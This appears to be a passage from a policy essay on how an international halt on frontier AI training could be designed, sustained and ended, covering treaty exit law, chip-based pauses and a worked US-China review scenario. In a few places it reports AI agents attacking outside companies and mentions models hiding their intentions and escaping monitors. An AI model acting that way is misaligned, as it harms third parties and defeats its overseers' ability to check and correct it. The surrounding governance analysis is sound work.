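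Americans fear that China would cheat on a halt, while the Chinese have reason to fear a halt that works. Good inspections would ease the American fear but make the Chinese one more justified, because a verified freeze would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Japan observed the naval treaty for more than a decade and could plainly see its rivals' shipyards, but it still resented its third place. Better verification can't solve this problem, but exit terms might, if China could see when the freeze would end or if the US gave it something in return.

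The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence". The Chinese government prefers a plainer name for them, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The latest result is the unwritten understanding of November on human control of military decisions. Amodei welcomes the hotline the governments also arranged for reporting AI incidents. It would let each side explain an accident before the other took it for an attack, and it could become useful for carrying out a halt, but it commits neither country to develop AI more slowly.

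### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model, so a cap on such training would forbid them something they can't do anyway. They could go on using existing models, and would share the protection if the danger is real. Based on narrow self-interest, they should favour a halt more than the US or China does.

They would object that a long freeze would leave them buying AI from the same two countries throughout, and that they might have little say in its terms, since the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would at first include only the US and China. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

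China has courted these governments. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build their own AI. If the US proposed a halt without such help, China could present itself as the defender of the countries the halt would leave behind. States without nuclear weapons were in a similar position when they bargained over extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

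A few countries without a leading developer have far more leverage. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. A halt that relied on limiting the supply of chips would need the cooperation of both Taiwan and the Netherlands. It would cost their companies sales, while other countries would only be giving up something they never planned to do.

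### What a few weeks can test

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about 2% of the 18.9 months after which Gan's illustrative pause becomes unsustainable. Even six weeks is only about 7%. That is too short for costs to build up, voters to lose patience, elections to replace the leaders who made the promise, or better algorithms to weaken any limit much. The company pauses therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the first and third steps of the erosion argument.

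The company slowdowns are more informative about how quickly work can stop and restart. OpenAI halted its most advanced training at short notice, and resumed its largest planned run within days of announcing that the run was on hold. In Gan's model, such a quick restart makes a pause easier to sustain. After a pause of several years, though, the engineers might have moved to other jobs and the data centres to other uses.

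The pauses also count slightly against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever holds back alone. OpenAI stopped twice without a promise from its rivals. Its agents had been attacking outside companies, and it might be held liable. This fits the essay *The Selfish Moratorium*, which predicts restraint when the developer itself has enough to lose. But OpenAI stopped only to repair particular faults and then went on. Its behaviour supports the idea that frightened developers will pause for repairs, but it doesn't show that they would give up a whole generation of models.

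None of the pauses tested the hardest parts of an agreement between rival states. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let METR in and could negotiate what it saw, whereas treaty inspectors would have to search the laboratories of a government that might be hiding something. Neither company had to persuade an adversary that its exit condition was met. Because the pauses were voluntary, resuming early would have embarrassed the company but broken no rule.

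Anthropic's decision in January will add a little evidence. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI continue, that would suggest its exit condition has some force even when waiting puts it at a disadvantage. If training begins on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic finished the safety work or only reached the end of the six weeks.

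## Exit terms that could keep an AI halt credible

A dozen halts are too few to show what exit terms achieve. Researchers have studied larger samples of ordinary treaties to learn how states arrange for them to end and how often states withdraw. Few of those treaties require states to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI, so the findings are only a rough guide to an AI halt.

### What states usually write into treaties

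The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of about 150 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were unsure how its benefits would turn out. Her earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), explains this with a model in which states that don't know who will gain most from a deal can sign it for a few years, see what happens and then renegotiate. Renegotiation takes time and resources, so it is worthwhile only if the parties learn enough in the meantime, and they learn little when they can't tell which results the agreement caused.

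Governments in an AI halt would be very unsure who was gaining from it, which favours a short first term. But after two years without a catastrophe, they still wouldn't know whether the halt had prevented one, so a review would need other evidence, such as safety test results.

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Many were routine, for example when states replaced an old labour convention with a newer one. Most members of most treaties stayed, so a right to leave doesn't usually lead to mass withdrawal. Downs and his colleagues would reply that most of these treaties were easy to keep.

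A state normally has to notify the other parties before it leaves an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in Koremenos and Nau's comparison of notice periods, *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Most of those agreements therefore require longer notice.

A government under pressure at home may want temporary relief from an agreement without leaving it. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model trade agreements with an escape clause, which lets a government break the rules for a while if it accepts a penalty. The penalty must be high enough to deter routine use, but low enough that governments would rather accept it than quit. With the right penalty, the clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, especially when governments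 can't predict the pressure they will face at home.

An escape clause works for tariffs because a government can raise a tariff and lower it later. A country that left an AI halt for six months could train a more capable model and keep it after rejoining. An escape clause for AI would therefore have to allow particular projects under supervision, such as a medical model, rather than suspend the whole halt.

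None of this research proves that better exit terms make a treaty last, because here too states choose terms to suit the agreement and the partner.

### The law on treaties without an exit clause

If a treaty has no provision for ending it, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. China is a party, and the United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Three of its articles matter most for an open-ended halt.

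Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. A halt "until it is safe" could therefore end lawfully once AI was safe, but the article does not specify who decides that. The International Court of Justice could settle a dispute over this between the US and China only if both accepted its jurisdiction in the case, and neither has agreed to this in advance.

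Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and still counts it as a member. A government that left an AI treaty with no exit clause would probably be breaking the treaty rather than withdrawing from it, whatever its reasons.

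Article 62 lets a party leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for signing, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. Finke thinks the most likely example for AI is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have. But negotiators already discuss that danger, so a government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

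Courts apply the article strictly. Hungary used it to defend ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. It cited the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected all three reasons and found that the parties could have expected environmental knowledge to advance. An AI halt is meant to let safety research advance, so a party could hardly cite that progress as an unforeseen reason to leave.

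The law therefore makes an open-ended treaty difficult to leave lawfully, but no harder to break. These rules also cover only binding treaties, so governments can drop a joint declaration at any time and lose only some of their reputation.

### Finke's two-stage agreement

Since none of the treaties Finke surveyed has criteria for ending it as a whole, he had no model to copy for relaxation conditions. He proposes four tests for them:

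- **Accuracy:** parties should be able to meet the condition only when the risks are under control, even if companies look for a cheap way to meet it or opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** states should keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked before.

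He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less afraid, he would expect them to give the last three tests more weight. He rates seven kinds of condition as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
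| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

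Only one exit condition scores high for accuracy: "progress in preparedness", meaning better safety research and a society better able to cope with AI. Nobody knows how to write such a condition yet. Finke describes a possible test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a halt that depended on the first result would have ended too soon.

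Finke proposes setting the exit conditions after the halt begins. The parties would accept a cap on training compute for five years and set up an organisation to draft the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disasters caused by social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

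The precedent is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), in which governments promised research and cooperation but no specific cuts. They agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke proposes the reverse order for AI, with limits first and the conditions for lifting them later, because AI moves faster than ozone depletion.

The plan would let governments sign before they agree on what counts as safe, and it names someone to work on a definition. But it leaves accuracy and verifiability, his first and third priorities, to a document that nobody has written. The parties would also negotiate the conditions after learning who was gaining from the halt, which could make compromise harder. An extension needs agreement too, so a party that wanted the halt to end would only have to reject the draft and wait. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset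 of members decide instead, but any subset that mattered would have to include both the US and China.

Five years is also more than three times the 18.9 months that Gan's illustrative pause stays supportable. The organisation could take five years to write the conditions, but the parties would need a chance to adjust the halt much sooner.

### How the other AI proposals would end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published two versions of its agreement, with different ways of deciding when to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues leave the decision to their American-Chinese council. They accept that five years might substantially reduce the risk, but think it might not be enough because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. They concede that keeping the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical".

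The other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Every party would have to accept an amendment ending it, so a single country could block one. Changing the compute limits would be far easier. The technical staff of a new international agency would propose a change, and a 15-member council would have 24 hours to look for consensus before a majority of those present decided. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap.

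This treaty would therefore be almost impossible to end but quite easy to loosen. Neither the US nor China would have a veto over the limits, although the treaty depends on both. Either country might refuse to obey a cap it had voted against. If one country thought a cap was too high, it might also refuse to hold back while the other trained larger models. The draft also has no test for whether a higher limit is safe, although the agency could examine models trained under the current limits to help it decide.

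Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, according to Gan, the US and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and research would be transparent. Setting the pause date six years ahead would give the two countries time to build up inspections before they needed them most, but also time to acquire more chips and argue about who should be ahead when the pause began.

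AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a different way to end a halt within the US. The government would first stop companies from improving frontier models, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers, and would lift the halt once less drastic rules were ready. Those rules might limit the share of computing power that companies spend on research, or cap the risk each company may take, as judged by several outside assessors. The US pause on funding for certain virus research ended in a similar way, when officials adopted a new policy.

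The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example of a risk cap. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%. The group admits that this is enormously high, but expects an unrestricted race to be worse. Publishing such a number would at least let people see what they were accepting, though many voters would probably find it outrageous. A national risk cap may also backfire. In Gan's simulations, capping the leader's monthly risk lowered the danger from the leader's own AI but raised the global danger when the follower kept racing.

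*Coordinated Pausing* proposes letting companies that pause development resume once they have analysed the dangerous ability that stopped them and put adequate precautions in place. This exit term works when the problem is a specific fault they can repair, as in OpenAI's case, but it is harder to apply to a halt prompted by systems nobody has built yet.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, summarise it in the opinion article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. Under their proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, while governments would gradually retire the old chips. The researchers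 claim that such a pause could last a decade or more.

The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it gets its mirrors from a single German company. Violating the pause would also take a huge number of chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. The researchers assume that the US and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing.

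The plan also addresses the growth in computing power that ends the pause in Gan's model. No review date can stop that growth. If the stock of training chips shrank, the time a secret programme needs to catch up could stay the same or grow. A country that wanted to restart would first have to rebuild its chip supply, and its rivals could see it doing so.

Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim of a decade still depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than two after ten years. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, the model would take about 1,700 chips, which inspectors would be much more likely to find. So the plan would probably also need limits on research, or a pause that slowed research a great deal by depriving it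 of chips.

It would also make the halt harder to lift. Even if researchers solved the safety problem in year four, developers might wait years for new training chips. People who fear a premature restart would welcome that delay, but those who fear an endless ban would see it as the danger Matthew Barnett described. The researchers suggest supervised scientific centres where training chips could still run declared experiments, according to the article's English version in Mint. Those centres could preserve some expertise and equipment for an orderly restart, but they would also be the most attractive place to cheat.

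### Reviews, defaults and judges

A scheduled review mainly addresses suspicion of motives, the second step of the erosion argument. A country that believes the halt serves its rival knows when it can object and need not wonder whether the halt will ever end. The review also lets the parties respond to rising costs. But governments can demand unrelated concessions in exchange for their consent, the weakness that destroyed the moratorium on digital customs duties. Finke adds that companies and campaigners would concentrate their lobbying on the review date.

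The rule for what happens if a review produces no agreement may matter more than the review itself, because the side it favors can get its way by refusing to agree. A halt that expires by default protects the parties from a permanent freeze, but it rewards threats and encourages preparation for a race. If the halt instead continues by default, it protects safety, but its supporters can block any end to it, as opponents of whaling have done for decades, and the losing side may conclude that it in effect signed a permanent ban.

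A compromise is to let the cap rise by one step if the parties can't agree, while inspections continue. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by refusing to agree. The party that wanted to restart would get a slightly higher cap, and the party that feared AI would avoid a sudden return to full speed. The serious drawback is that the cap could rise while researchers still had good evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues want conservative limits because nobody can predict when a larger model will become dangerous. The rule therefore suits only people who think small steps are survivable.

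Naming a judge addresses the dispute over what "safe" means, but the Italian lockdown and the whaling commission show that a clear decision-maker does not guarantee trust. Italy's government could decide when the lockdown ended, and the commission had a voting procedure. Governments would argue over the judge's appointment and might reject its verdict. Finke points out that a council of experts could be more or less cautious than the governments, or give more weight to unemployment than to extinction. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors, and warns that a malicious government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

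Separating the evidence from the decision to lift the halt would probably help. Experts from several countries could report what the tests found and how confident they were in the findings, while governments decided how much risk to accept. Governments could still reject the experts' findings, but they would have to do so in public. Two rival governments could accept this more easily than handing the decision to a body that might outvote them.

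Publishing the evidence addresses the third step, the loss of public belief, because regular test results might be voters' only reminder of the danger during a successful halt. It would also make it harder for a government to claim that the research supported whatever it already wanted. The If Anyone Builds It draft would give governments only a summary of test results unless the agency's head decided that protecting humanity required sharing more.

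There are good reasons to withhold some results. A report on how a model escaped its monitors could help others copy the method, and much safety research also helps developers build stronger models. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the work they do with computing power reserved for safety, because a company gains little from secretly improving its models if competitors get the results. It admits that companies might then avoid experiments on their real systems, which would make the research less useful.

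### Sharing benefits and burdens

The erosion argument starts with what people give up by waiting, and continued access to existing models reduces that loss. All the main proposals allow this access, and the hardwired pause would go further by making such models cheaper to run on specialised chips. But the companies whose models won approval would face no new competitors. The Berkeley researchers warn in Mint that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators intervened. Such a company would have a reason to lobby against lifting the halt.

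Foreign governments would care which countries' models were approved. If most were American, China would have to rely on its rival's technology or use weaker models of its own. Approving models from several countries would reduce this concern, though it would not close the capability gap between them.

Compensation could also help keep countries in a halt. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and developing countries had extra time to phase them out. In an AI halt, the leading country could offer others cheap access to its models, help with other technology or looser trade restrictions. It could withdraw these benefits if a recipient cheated, which would give recipients another reason to comply.

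Compensating a country with ordinary AI chips would help it catch up in secret. Chips that can only run approved models would avoid most of that danger. Compensation can keep a country in the halt only while the halt still benefits the country providing it. In Gan's main example, each country gains only 0.044 from cooperating rather than racing by month 18, and both lose from cooperating by month 24. Repeated compensation would also encourage the recipient to complain before every renewal.

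Equal limits are meant to address the complaint that a halt keeps rivals behind the leader, but a common cap could still do that. A country that trained its best models before the halt would keep using them, while the other could not build their equal. Japan objected to a fixed ratio of warships, and a common cap could preserve a similar ratio in AI capability without stating it. The parties could let the follower train a model as capable as the leader's, under inspection, before the follower's own halt began. That would remove the clearest grievance, but the leader would give up its advantage and a second country would hold a frontier model. Closer rivals also have more trouble sustaining a pause in Gan's model.

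### Racing before a known expiry

The sprint that Finke fears at the end of a halt is most likely if developers are confident that nobody will renew the agreement. They could buy chips, build data centres and hire engineers while the cap was still in force. All of this might be legal, and it would benefit the companies that started training first when the cap expired. The AI Futures Project identifies the same problem in a pause that lets companies run models but not train them, since companies could use the models to produce data for later training.

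Finke suggests widening the limits to cover such preparation, but admits that this would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to decide whether a new data centre was meant to serve customers or to train a model next spring. Hiding the date would not help much, because the parties have to know when to renew.

Raising the cap in stages is more practical. Suppose it stands at 10^24 FLOP and triples every six months once the halt ends. The fifth increase, two years after the first, would take it past 10^26. Until then, a company that had stockpiled enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run could not legally carry it out. The company would still benefit from having better algorithms ready, and a government that intended to cheat would benefit from the chips. But a modest first increase makes it much less valuable to be first on the day the halt ends, which was the reason to race.

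A staged ending requires inspections to continue after the halt formally ends, so the agreement needs one date for loosening the training cap and a later date for ending inspections. A government that accepted the first date but refused the second would give its rivals useful information about its plans.

### Leaving with notice

A withdrawal clause gives an unhappy party a lawful alternative to cheating and gives the others time to respond. Finke bases his four-month withdrawal period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre. The fastest company so far took about four months to build one, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

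The If Anyone Builds It draft requires twelve months' notice before a country withdraws. During that year, the country would have to give the agency control of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. After it left, other members could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. These terms prevent a country from using lawful withdrawal to start a race. But they make lawful withdrawal so unattractive that a country determined to leave would probably just break the treaty, and the others would lose the warning that notice is meant to give.

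A longer notice period gives diplomats more time, but it isn't always safer, because it also binds the parties that want to stay. On Gan's figures, a follower that started secret work in month 12, on the day it gave notice, would reach the frozen frontier in month 20 or 21. The leader could resume in month 16 if the notice period were four months, but if it were twelve, the leader would have to wait until month 24 unless inspectors caught the follower first. A long notice period therefore needs a rule that frees the other parties at once if the departing country turns inspectors away.

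### One halt at its first review

Suppose the US and China begin a halt that caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP, when the best models were trained with 10^26 FLOP. The US is ahead. The first term lasts 18 months, and an international panel publishes its findings in month 12. Both governments must agree to renew the halt. If they don't, inspections continue, and the cap triples in month 18 and every six months after that. Either country can leave on four months' notice, but if it refuses inspections, the other may resume immediately.

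In month 12, the panel reports that researchers still can't reliably tell when an advanced model is hiding its intentions. The United States wants to renew the halt, but China wants to leave because its economy is weak and it sees no reason to spend another 18 months in second place.

If Beijing refused to renew, the cap would rise to 3 × 10^24 in month 18 and 9 × 10^24 in month 24. If training became three times as efficient each year, developers in both countries could then lawfully match the old frontier in about month 26, compared with about month 50 if the cap never rose. Refusal would bring that date forward by two years, but the governments would still have eight months after the first increase to negotiate again. If restrictions on research limited the yearly efficiency gain to a factor of 1.5, developers would not match the old frontier until month 36.

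Beijing could also give notice in month 12 and be free of the halt in month 16. Washington would be free on the same day, with better models and probably more chips. Leaving would therefore be a poor choice for Beijing unless it expects to overtake Washington or has already prepared in secret. Threatening to leave may still be effective, because Washington would lose the halt too.

The most likely result is therefore a negotiation in which Beijing asks for concessions in return for accepting another 18 months. Washington could offer chips that run only approved models, more Chinese experts on the panel, and a promise that Chinese developers may train a model equal to the best American one before the cap rises for anyone else. American politicians would object to rewarding a rival for obeying an agreement it had already signed. Washington would also have to guess whether Beijing really meant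 to leave, and a concession now would encourage the same demand at the next review.

The other proposals would handle the dispute differently. Under Finke's, the first renewal decision would come in year five, and before then Beijing could justify leaving only by citing extraordinary events. A weak economy would hardly qualify, so Beijing would have to wait or interpret the clause loosely. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the halt would continue even if Beijing objected, unless Beijing gave up its large chip clusters or broke the treaty.

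If the panel is right about hidden intentions, those stricter terms might be safer while Beijing obeyed them. The terms in the example make it easier for Beijing to stay in the halt. But if the talks fail, the example's terms allow larger training runs six months after the panel has warned that nobody can tell whether the resulting models are safe.
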